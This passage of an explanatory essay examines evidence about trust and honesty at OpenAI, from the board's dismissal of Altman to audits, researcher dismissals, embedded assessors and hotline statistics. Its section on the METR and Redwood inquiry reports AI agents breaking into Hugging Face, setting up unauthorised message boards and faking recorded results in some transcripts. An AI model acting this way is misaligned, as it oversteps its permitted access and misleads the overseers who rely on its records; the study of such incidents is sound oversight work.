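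These versions are compatible, because a board can lose trust in an executive over what he says about safety without objecting to a particular product. But some of the examples are weaker than others. Taylor and Summers replied that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months. If OpenAI expected little from the launch, not telling the board was a much smaller failing than it now seems.

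Toner also accused Altman of lying to other directors to push her off the board after she published a paper that displeased him. In his deposition, Sutskever recalled discussing her possible removal with Altman and said he had supported it at one point because he considered her article "not far from obviously inappropriate." He remembered no details of the conversation, so his testimony confirms that Altman discussed removing her but not that Altman lied to other directors. Sutskever's past support for her removal also makes him a more useful witness on Altman, because it shows he had not taken Toner's side all along.

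Toner told the Wall Street Journal that during the crisis an OpenAI lawyer, whom she did not name, warned her that Altman's dismissal could bring down the company. The lawyer said she would breach her fiduciary duties (a director's legal obligations to the organisation) if she did not resign immediately. She called this an "intimidation" tactic. A lawyer who sincerely expected the company to collapse might have said much the same thing as advice, and outsiders cannot know how it sounded.

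Sutskever's testimony supports part of Toner's account of that week. He recalled executives telling the board that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that destroying the company would be inconsistent with its mission. He said Toner answered that it would be consistent. Robison reports that Toner defended much the same position in an interview nearly two years before Sutskever testified.

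### Why did nearly everyone sign the staff letter?

Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reinstated Altman. People often take the letter as a vote of confidence in him, and for many signatories it probably was. He was a successful leader, and the board had removed him without giving staff a detailed reason.

But employees had other reasons to sign. They owned equity that would lose most of its value if OpenAI fell apart. They had been told it would fall apart, and each new signature made that more likely, since a company can't run without its staff. Anyone who didn't sign would also have stood out to colleagues and, if Altman returned, to him. An employee who distrusted Altman could therefore have signed out of self-interest or concern for the company, or through preference falsification.

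Employees had so many reasons to sign that a signature is weak evidence of trust in Altman. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half the staff trusted him and half did not, and that 98% of the first group signed and 90% of the second. An outsider who learned that a particular employee had signed should then raise their estimate of the chance that this person trusted Altman from 50% to only 52%. Not signing would be stronger evidence, because 83% of the non-signers would be people who did not trust him. Some real non-signers, though, may have had unrelated reasons, such as being on holiday.

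Sutskever also signed, though he had recently called for Altman's dismissal and voted for it. According to Observer, he explained at the trial, "I felt that had I not done this, the company would be destroyed", and called the move a "Hail Mary". Soon after the dismissal, he had said publicly that he regretted his part in it.

His explanation is believable because he could prefer Altman's return to the end of OpenAI without changing his mind about Altman's honesty. Staff who signed the letter were saying what they wanted to happen next, and people who disagreed about Altman could sign it. The letter is better evidence that very few employees would rather lose the company than have Altman back.

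The reaction surprised Sutskever, who testified that he had not expected employees "to feel strongly either way." Because of the secrecy, he had little chance to find out beforehand, and the board had no tested case to show staff, although the directors might have chosen to say more once Altman was gone.

### The law firm's review

On 8 December 2023, a special committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to review the dismissal. Altman had already returned, so any employee who spoke to the lawyers was talking about the current chief executive.

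The firm interviewed dozens of people, including former directors and executives, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents, according to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024. Its investigation covered the management and governance issues that people had raised with the old board, as well as others the lawyers found themselves.

WilmerHale concluded that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that the old board had acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry or letting Altman respond. It also found that the board had been within its rights to dismiss him, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal." The new board then expressed full confidence in Altman and Brockman.

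Both sides could find support in the review. Taylor said it had concluded that the old board "acted in good faith" (OODA Loop, 2024). The lawyers also found that the board's public statement, including its complaint about candour, had accurately described the board's reasons. That finding is about what the directors believed. The summary does not examine Sutskever's allegations or identify which were true, and conduct that does not require dismissal can still include some lying.

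Taylor and Summers later wrote that the review had rejected the idea that any AI safety concern made it necessary to replace Altman. That goes a little further than the summary, which only describes what motivated the old board. The finding about the board's motives could be correct even if Altman misinformed Murati about a safety review, because the directors could have treated that as a matter of trust.

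OpenAI never published a full report of the review, and one may never have been written. OODA Loop wrote in 2024 that the lawyers had submitted their report, but according to Tech Brew, a 2026 New Yorker investigation found that the review had produced no written report. OpenAI mentioned several briefings to the special committee in its summary. Taylor and Summers had defended the review as thorough and said the committee carefully considered "ample input" from Toner and McCauley.

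A spoken report protects both frightened witnesses and the company, because nobody can leak it or demand it in a lawsuit. But without a written report, outsiders, and perhaps future directors, can't check whether the lawyers asked Kwon about the safety review or how they dealt with Murati's role as a source.

It is unclear how safe witnesses felt. *An OA update*, a forum post from the time, relays an unnamed source's claim that WilmerHale was not offering confidentiality and was looking narrowly at the dismissal. OpenAI describes a broader scope. If the firm did not offer confidentiality, some employees probably told its lawyers less than they knew. Sutskever, whom the firm interviewed, testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but said he had been too removed from the process to judge its integrity.

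### What the New Yorker's reporters added

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published their New Yorker investigation in April 2026, after talking to more than 100 people. They obtained Sutskever's memos, about 70 pages. They also had more than 200 pages of notes from Dario Amodei, who had led safety work at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quotes their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

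Marantz said in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI* that no single piece of evidence was decisive. The case against Altman consists of many small episodes, and nearly any one of them has a possible innocent explanation. Amodei's notes strengthen that case because he wrote them while at OpenAI and left well before Murati gave Sutskever her screenshots. "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself," he wrote. But he was in conflict with Altman at the time, and his notes can't confirm anything that happened in 2023.

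Farrow wrote that in late 2022 Altman told the board a safety panel had approved features of a forthcoming model. Toner, a director, asked for the paperwork and found that the panel had not approved the most controversial ones. This episode is more useful than most of the memo because anyone who has the paperwork can compare it with what Altman said. The comparison still depends on the directors' memory of his words, unless someone wrote them down. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy*, which recounts the episode, adds that Altman disputes or does not recall several of the events in the investigation.

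The reporters also found allegations that appeared untrue. People throughout the industry repeated serious claims about Altman's private life to them, often as common knowledge. Farrow said that after months of work they had found no evidence for the most serious one. He said Altman's rivals were promoting such claims, and that intermediaries for Musk, some paid by him, had supplied dossiers. Musk declined to be interviewed, but other intermediaries responded on his behalf during fact-checking.

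An outsider who judged those claims by how many people made them would have believed them. Farrow thought the false stories also made the better-supported criticism harder to see.

Altman talked to the reporters more than a dozen times. According to Farrow, he described himself as a people-pleaser, acknowledged that this had caused problems and said he had changed. Someone who hates to disappoint people might tell two executives what each wants to hear without planning to deceive either. That would explain Sutskever's story about Pachocki and some of Murati's complaints. It would less naturally explain a false statement about what a safety panel had approved, and it would not make Altman's statements any more reliable for a director who had to act on them.

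### What did the oath and cross-examination add?

Musk's lawsuit accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning OpenAI's charitable mission to enrich themselves. Altman's removal was a side issue, but Musk's lawyers used it to attack Altman's honesty, and several people who had said little in public testified under oath.

Cross-examination was most useful when the questions were specific. Eddy, who was working for OpenAI and wanted to weaken the memo, repeatedly asked "who told you?" and learned more about its sources than anyone had published before. Molo's first question to Altman at the trial was "Are you completely trustworthy?" Altman replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that business associates had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman answered, "I have heard people say that." Neither answer helps establish what Altman told Murati about the safety review.

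Altman told the court that he disagreed with the testimony depicting him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also disputed Musk's account of the company's history, saying that Musk had demanded control of OpenAI and later acted out of jealousy while building a competitor. Elsewhere, he has denied the memo's claim that Y Combinator fired him. The memo's account of the firing was third-hand, so his denial deserves at least as much weight.

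Sutskever did not disclose the value of his OpenAI shares in his deposition because his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, had told him not to. At trial he put it at roughly $7 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Readers of his testimony could then see how much he stood to lose if OpenAI lost the case.

Sutskever still had that interest, and the others, when he testified under oath. He thought OpenAI was probably paying his legal fees, "because I don't know who else it would be." The shares and the fees gave him reasons to go easy on the company, but his new AI firm, Safe Superintelligence, competes with it. Confirming the accusations in his memo hurt a company in which he had a fortune, which makes that part of his testimony more credible. His admission about second-hand knowledge helped OpenAI, but it also embarrassed him, and the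 questions about Lightcap and Kwon would have been hard to answer any other way.

Other witnesses had interests too. Murati had founded her own AI company, Musk owned a rival to OpenAI, and Altman was defending his job. Altman said he had no direct equity in OpenAI but confirmed an indirect interest through Y Combinator. Musk's lawyers pointed to Altman's stakes in other companies that do business with OpenAI, which according to Axios include the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion.

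The deposition also took place nearly two years after the events, and Sutskever could not remember exactly what D'Angelo had asked for or whether he had shown Murati the finished memo. When Eddy asked how he had obtained a screenshot of texts between Brockman and Altman, he said he didn't remember. She then suggested that Murati had supplied it, and he replied, "Oh, I think they came from Mira Murati, yes." He may have been right, but we can't tell from the transcript whether he remembered this once prompted or just accepted Eddy's suggestion.

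Lawyers also limited what Sutskever said. He described Altman telling him and Pachocki conflicting things, one of the few episodes he knew partly first-hand, and Eddy asked whether he had perceived that as lying. Agnolucci objected that the questioning bordered on harassment, Eddy moved on to another page of the memo, and Sutskever never answered. The separate memo about Brockman was also missing from the deposition. Musk's side complained that they had not received it, and Agnolucci said they had never asked for it.

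On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late, Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jury therefore did not have to weigh any of this evidence. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the claims. The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission, Fortune (2026) noted, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. Even a full victory for Musk would not have settled the old board's complaint, because the case concerned promises about a charity, not what Altman had told his colleagues.

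## Can an outside auditor learn what staff are afraid to say?

An outside auditor can learn a lot from a lab's records. Learning from staff is harder because they still work for the company after the audit ends and may fear retaliation for what they say. The most detailed public account of the terms of such an audit comes from an inquiry at OpenAI in July and August 2026. About five weeks after the inquiry's report came out, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been the auditors' technical contact.

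### The METR and Redwood inquiry

After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI let three outsiders study what the agents had done. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from the testing group METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes their working conditions at length, so readers can judge those as well as the findings.

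The three spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned only the first, but invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data. They took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 of free credits to run OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place that day, which Hugging Face's account and the records the investigators saw supported. The investigators could not check OpenAI's reason for choosing the start date.

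The two sides agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested. They covered which AI models took part, what instructions the models had and how they behaved. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the quality of its own investigation and its plans to fix the problem. It also excluded earlier incidents during training and a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

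Those exclusions limit what we can learn about fear from the inquiry. Employees who are afraid of an executive are most likely to hold back who ignored a warning or approved a shortcut. The investigators had no mandate to assess such decisions, so their success in getting staff to talk about AI agents doesn't show that staff would have talked as freely about their bosses.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. When OpenAI removed something, the two sides tried to agree on wording to describe the gap. The report opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to the conclusions. METR accepted similar limits for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which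 covered several companies. Each company approved what non-public information METR could disclose.

OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the investigators changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. In a footnote, they explain that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. They write that this concern "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but add that "we stand by our substantive claims and conclusions".

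The admission makes the investigators more credible, since outsiders would not have known without it. But they do not identify the judgement calls, so a reader can't correct for them. It is safest to trust the factual findings more than the tone, because OpenAI or Hugging Face could have contradicted a wrong number, but nobody can contradict a criticism the investigators left out. Their praise for OpenAI's openness is harder to weigh. The company earned it by handing over much more data when they asked, but they would also have had a reason to praise a less helpful company.

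### Checking records the company chose

OpenAI supplied all the data. On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts, which are records of what an agent did and how it reasoned. OpenAI had selected these by searching for signs of the break-in. The investigators pointed out in a draft that the set was incomplete. On the third visit, OpenAI gave them 1,196 transcripts selected by a much simpler rule, which was meant to include every agent that had used a particular message board during the attack.

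The investigators then tested whether their set of transcripts was missing anything important. They had a separate copy of the messages on the board, so they picked 100 at random and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. If OpenAI had held back the transcripts of agents that wrote a fifth of the messages, about 20 of the 100 would have had no match.

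Both datasets came from OpenAI, so this check can't rule out that somebody removed the same agents from both, though nothing suggests that anyone did. The check still made it much harder to mislead the investigators. Before it, a convenient choice of search terms would have been enough to mislead them, without anyone lying. To get past the check, someone would have had to doctor two large datasets in the same way, and other employees might have noticed.

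Records can also be wrong before a company selects them. In roughly 7% of the transcripts, the agents had faked some of the recorded results. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of the technique, but couldn't exclude subtler ones. In an inquiry into people, the equivalent would be an executive who deletes messages or tells colleagues to phone instead of writing.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's own models, do most of the analysis. Copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues say the model made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. They saw no sign that it lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

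### What the interviews added

The investigators asked to speak to researchers working on the incident, talked to nine of them in some depth, and found them forthcoming. Several said that the models had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, well before the period OpenAI had put in scope.

OpenAI had already described those earlier boards at a security conference, so the researchers weren't revealing a secret. But the example shows why an auditor needs to talk to employees as well as read files. An auditor who has only the records for 26 June to 13 July might never learn that the problem began in May unless an employee mentions it.

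Interviews and records therefore work best in that order. An employee tells the auditor where to look, the auditor finds the records, and the published finding relies on the records. This also protects the employee, because the auditor doesn't need to quote anyone. The method works only if the auditor can get records the company did not offer. In this inquiry, the investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves.

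The nine interviews also took place before OpenAI dismissed the three researchers. The researchers say that, until then, staff could disagree openly and the company encouraged them to consult outside experts. If they are right, the nine interviewees had less to worry about than anyone an auditor interviews at OpenAI today.

### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

The Wall Street Journal reported on 1 October 2026 that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the inquiry, and Balesni had also worked on OpenAI's own investigation of the break-in. Wang helped lead a programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

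OpenAI said the three researchers it dismissed had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). It later told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR. On 9 October it said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

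The day before, the three had published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In it, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, answer the allegations they had heard. They and their social media posts give this picture:

| | Conduct at issue | Reply | Records that could test the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, which he says is the reason OpenAI gave him | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that OpenAI was still writing | His messages to METR and the policies at the time |
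| Balesni | His contacts with outsiders while working on commitments between companies to keep models monitorable | Board members and senior executives knew of the work, and he took out sensitive details before sharing anything | The documents he shared and his managers' replies |
| Wang | She accessed an executive's email, which she says is the reason OpenAI gave her | The company gave her access for recruiting, and IT failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes | Her request to IT and the time she opened the email |

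All three deny leaking information for a September article in The Information about whether people could still monitor OpenAI's newest model. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that nobody can monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which they say OpenAI never raised with them.

Both sides agree that Korbak talked to METR, Balesni shared material outside the company, and Wang opened an email meant for someone else. They disagree about whether any of this broke a rule and whether rule-breaking was the real reason for the dismissals.

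An outsider can't settle either point because OpenAI holds nearly all the records in the last column of the table. It may have fair reasons to withhold them, such as protecting employees' privacy and the secrets in the documents. It may also have found violations that the three have not mentioned.

Even complete records of what the three did might not reveal the motive. An outsider would also need to know whether other employees did similar things and kept their jobs. It would also help to know how OpenAI's investigation began, because an investigation that starts with critics will mostly find critics' violations.

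### Why a justified dismissal can still silence people

Colleagues have to react to the dismissals without seeing the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an OpenAI engineer thinks there is an 80% chance that the company is telling the truth about the dismissals. If it isn't, she thinks that speaking frankly to an auditor would carry a 10% chance of being fired. The conversation then carries a 2% risk of losing her job (20% of 10%). If she would also lose $2 million in unvested shares, her expected loss is $40,000, and she gains nothing from the conversation. She may avoid the auditor even though she mostly believes her employer.

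An engineer who is certain that the dismissals were fair may become more cautious too. If OpenAI had said that someone sent a particular kind of document to an outside group, she could avoid doing that and otherwise carry on as before. Korbak and colleagues write that everyone at the company is instead "left guessing where the line is". A sensible person in that position will stay well away from the line, and so stop doing some things that the company allows.

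OpenAI could reduce this effect without reopening the three cases by setting out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, as the letter asks. This would help staff whether or not the dismissals were justified.

The company also has a reasonable case for enforcing its rules firmly. It said it can't do its work "without a high degree of trust". If safety staff decided for themselves which secrets to share, product teams might shut them out, as Joshua Achiam warned in 2024, and the lab would be more nervous about letting auditors in.

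Wang wrote that the message to those who remain is that they could be next if they raise concerns or work closely with outside groups. She knows her former colleagues well, but she was predicting how they would react, and her warning may have frightened some of them. Nobody has published a measurement of whether OpenAI staff now say less. The three researchers feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to end its work with METR or to restrict auditors' access. That fear has only partly come true. In November OpenAI announced further work with METR, though on terms that critics found narrow.

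### Auditors who need the client

Auditors, like employees, can be afraid of the company. METR's worry about future invitations is an example of this old problem, and the best experiment on it comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe the experiment in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have their pollution audited. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client. Researchers worked with the state regulator on a two-year trial with 473 plants. For about half of the plants, chosen at random, the trial assigned an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated some of these auditors' measurements without warning, and in the second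 year the auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Of every 100 plants, 93 had a clean report, and if all the reported violations were real, 52 of those 93 were breaking the limit. The audits cost money, but a clean report should have lowered a regulator's estimate of the chance of a violation only from 59% to about 56%.

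Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The difference also appeared among auditors who worked under both systems, so it was not only due to honest people replacing dishonest ones. The plants responded by polluting less.

The experiment tested the whole package, so it can't show how much each part contributed. Measuring smoke is also much easier than judging an AI lab, because there is a legal limit and a second engineer can repeat the reading. Still, a routine, legally required audit was worth strikingly little when the client could replace the auditor.

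METR takes no fee. It depends on companies mainly for access, and paying it from a central fund would not change that. Assigning auditors at random might, if companies had to admit whichever auditor they were given. METR could then write a harsher report without worrying that OpenAI would invite somebody gentler next time. But few organisations can do this work, and some of them also collaborate with the labs on research.

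Repeat measurements would be easier to copy. A second team could analyze the same transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions, and the two teams could then compare their findings. OpenAI would have to keep the records and let more people see them, but nobody would need to recreate the incident.

### When staff have a script

Workers may give false answers even to independent auditors. The Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour rights group, collected accounts from 670 workers at 40 garment factories in eight countries for *Looking for a Quick Fix* (2005). Workers said managers told them what to say to auditors about hours and pay. Some had been threatened, while others went along because they could lose their jobs if a bad audit led the factory to lose orders. The group campaigns against weak audits and did not choose the factories at random, so its report shows that coaching happens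 but not how common it is.

Like preference falsification, coaching can mislead an auditor more than silence does, because the auditor may mistake the workers' matching answers for corroboration.

Audit results may also depend on the auditor. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of factories that supply large brands. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory, rather than the brand, paid for the audit, and when they had inspected the same factory before. Factories may have improved between visits, which could explain some of this. But the finding is a reason for caution about the long relationships that METR and other groups have with labs, even though auditors also learn from those relationships where to look.

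There is no public evidence that any AI lab has coached staff before an audit. But even without coaching, lab employees can have the factory workers' second motive, because many own shares in the company and a damning audit could make those shares worth less. An auditor can make scripts and threats harder to enforce by questioning people alone, away from the office, and choosing them from a full staff list, but these precautions don't change what employees think a bad report would do to the share price.

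### The embedded assessors at OpenAI

On 12 September 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Sam Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI. The first arrangements followed two months later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the organisations that are to examine the company's models, safeguards and monitoring from inside.

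According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people working within OpenAI for four months. They can talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

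An employee who seeks out an auditor is more likely than most to have something worth hearing, and this rule gives her a strong reason not to come forward. She could still write to a journalist, who has no duty to tell the company. So the rule, which OpenAI presumably intended to control confidential information, could lead to more leaks. An auditor who hears only from the approved employees also can't tell how they differ from everyone else, though they may be excellent witnesses and OpenAI may have picked them simply because they know the subject.

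According to terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo also can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. One benefit of the rule is that it stops one person's grudge or misunderstanding from appearing in a report as a finding. A similar rule would have improved Ilya Sutskever's memo about Altman.

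Asking the company to confirm an employee's account could identify her. If she says a manager stopped a test early and Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm it, OpenAI can check which of the approved employees worked on that test. Apollo could ask for the records of several tests instead, but that won't work for a remark made in a corridor, which may be what she wanted to report.

If OpenAI refuses to confirm a claim, Apollo can say so publicly and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Readers still won't know whether the claim is true, because OpenAI might refuse if the claim is false, embarrassing or impossible for it to check.

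Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to have permission to talk to employees. She also complained that "nobody has access to internal Slack." Old Slack messages would be especially useful because staff wrote them before they knew an auditor might read them. Permanent access would become less useful over time, since people would start writing with the auditor in mind. It would also expose many private conversations unrelated to safety.

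OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list and have a way to get official statements about things they learn informally.

Transluce has published the clearest account of the terms it works under. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project, due to start in early December, on the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour in its models. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant any further access they request. Transluce will publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

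Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, even though outsiders have no other way to test them. Its full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so an uncomfortable result about an internal model would reach some people with authority over the company, but not the public.

| | Old system in Gujarat | New system in Gujarat | METR and Redwood inquiry | Transluce pilot |
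|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor? | The plant | Random assignment | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Who paid? | The plant | A central fund | Nobody, but OpenAI gave free credits | Nobody, but OpenAI covers computing costs |
| Who could see the full findings? | The state regulator | The state regulator | OpenAI | The board's safety committee |

Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, has a different relationship with OpenAI. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work, and cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A company that might buy an auditor can influence it even without paying for the audit. OpenAI's rules for the assessors do include a section on conflicts of interest and cooling-off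 periods.

### The auditors promised to the White House

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The agreement implements a voluntary accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due a month after the deadline for hiring auditors, so the companies may settle the terms of their audits before the auditors have standards to measure against.

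According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord. He finds that plausible but thinks the assessments fall well short of what Altman promised on 12 September. If the White House accepts them, other companies will have little reason to offer more. The assessments' terms could also influence what people expect of compulsory audits, which Illinois will require from 2028.

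The evidence from Gujarat suggests that the companies should not choose their own auditors. The accord's signatories could pay into a common fund and let an outside body assign the auditors. A second team could repeat part of the work. With six companies and a handful of qualified auditors, the assignments would be far less random than in Gujarat, but a company at least could not drop an auditor for writing a critical report.

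Better auditors would still depend on what employees dared to tell them. An auditor would need a full staff list from which to choose interviewees, and permission to talk to anyone without telling the company. The company could keep its right to remove trade secrets from the report, and the auditor could still be required to corroborate a claim before publishing it. The auditor could also tell readers in a sentence what protection its witnesses had. The published summary of WilmerHale's review omitted this information.

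Auditors could also publish a few numbers without waiting for new rules: how many employees they asked to interview, how many of those interviews the company refused, how many took place without a manager or company lawyer in the room, and how often the company refused to confirm something an employee had told them. These numbers would reveal little about any source, because the company would already know most of the numbers.

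## Are anonymous reports reliable?

An employee who won't talk to an approved auditor can still send an unsigned note to a hotline or speak anonymously to a reporter. At the typical company with a hotline, investigators find about a third of anonymous reports at least partly right, compared with half of signed ones. Nobody has worked out a similar rate for AI labs. Some anonymous claims about the labs have proved correct, most clearly when the source supplied a document, but others still can't be checked.

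### Company hotlines

Hotlines provide the best evidence because somebody investigates the reports and records the outcome. NAVEX's *Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Report 2026* (2026) covers 2.37 million reports that 4,052 organisations received in 2025. NAVEX sells hotlines, so it has a commercial interest in presenting them as useful. Its figures describe its own customers and leave out organisations that received fewer than ten reports that year. Many of those are probably just small, but they would include any where people were too scared to use the hotline.

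At the median organisation, 55% of reports were anonymous. Safecall (2026), another hotline company, reports 56% for its own cases. But NAVEX's breakdown by type of complaint implies that only about 28% of all 2.37 million reports were anonymous. This share is lower than the median because large organisations supply many of the reports and tend to have lower rates of anonymous reporting.

The share of reports that are anonymous also depends on what a company counts as a report. At the median organisation, people withheld their names in 71% of web reports and 50% of phone reports, but in only 3% of those made in other ways, such as in a conversation with a manager. A company that logs such conversations will therefore seem to have employees who are more willing to give their names than a company that doesn't.

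NAVEX calls a report "substantiated" if an investigation finds it correct or partly correct. The median organisation substantiated 34% of its anonymous reports and 50% of its named ones. Part of that gap may come from what people report rather than from anonymity itself:

| Type of complaint | Share that was anonymous | Share that companies substantiated |
|---|---|---|
| Imminent threat to people, animals or property | 7% | 83% |
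| Data privacy | 8% | 74% |
| Misuse of company assets | 21% | 74% |
| Retaliation | 31% | 16% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Harassment | 41% | 45% |

People usually sign reports about threats and lost data, which an investigator can often confirm by looking. They withhold their names more often when they accuse someone of harassment or discrimination, where it may be one person's word against another's. Web reports are more often anonymous than phone reports, yet companies substantiate more of them (39% against 33%), so something besides anonymity must affect whether a report is substantiated.

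### What does "unsubstantiated" mean?

NAVEX defines an unsubstantiated report as one that an investigation finds inaccurate. It puts reports with too little information in a separate category and leaves them out of the calculation. But an investigator who finds no evidence often can't tell whether the alleged misconduct happened, and companies may label such reports differently.

Suppose that 60 of every 100 reports are true, whether signed or anonymous. Investigators might confirm 50 of those 60 when they can question the reporter. When they can't question an anonymous reporter, they might confirm only 34 and group the other 26 with the false reports. That would produce exactly the gap in NAVEX's figures, even though the anonymous reporters were just as truthful. Hotlines let anonymous reporters log back in to answer questions, but at the median organisation only 31% of them returned.

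Putting vague reports in a separate category can also make anonymous reports look more reliable than they are. If a company sets aside 40 of 100 anonymous reports as too vague and confirms 20 of the remaining 60, its substantiation rate is 33%, although it has confirmed only 20% of the reports it received.

Retaliation complaints have the lowest rate in the table and matter most for judging how safe it is to speak. Some employees who complain are surely mistaken about why a manager treated them badly. But a manager who did punish a critic can usually give another reason, and the investigator works for the same company. An outsider can't tell from the 16% figure how much each explanation contributes.

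A substantiated report isn't always true, because managers decide what to believe. Accounting professors Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch compared first-hand and second-hand reports in more than two million NAVEX records from 2004 to 2017. Managers were 47.7% more likely to substantiate the second-hand reports, according to the professors' summary, *Are Secondhand Internal Whistleblowing Reports Credible?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019). If managers substantiated 40 of every 100 first-hand reports, they would substantiate about 59 of every 100 second-hand ones.

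Stubben and Welch suggest that people seldom pass on petty complaints about things that happened to someone else. People who saw serious misconduct may also have taken part in it and be afraid to report it themselves. These explanations imply that second-hand reports really are better on average.

However, experiments in *Not just hearsay and rumor* (Stubben, Burris and colleagues, 2024) suggest another reason. Managers suspected first-hand reporters of acting in their own interest, and assumed that people would pass on only legitimate concerns about others. A manager who thinks this way may believe a second-hand report too readily, or dismiss a true complaint because the person making it was the victim.

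A second-hand report needs to be checked with the people it names, which Ilya Sutskever did not do for his memo about Sam Altman.

### Do more reports mean more problems?

A rise in hotline reports could mean that a company is getting worse or that its staff are more willing to speak. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, tested this with nearly two million reports to more than 1,000 listed US firms. Firms that received more reports went on to have fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits.

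Stubben and Welch's *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives figures from an earlier version of their study. It compares firms one standard deviation apart in hotline use, roughly the difference between an average firm and one with a busier hotline than five in six others. The firm with the busier hotline had 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits the next year. Over three years, it had 6.9% fewer, and its settlements totaled 20.4% less. Stubben and Welch found no sign that busier hotlines went with more reports to regulators.

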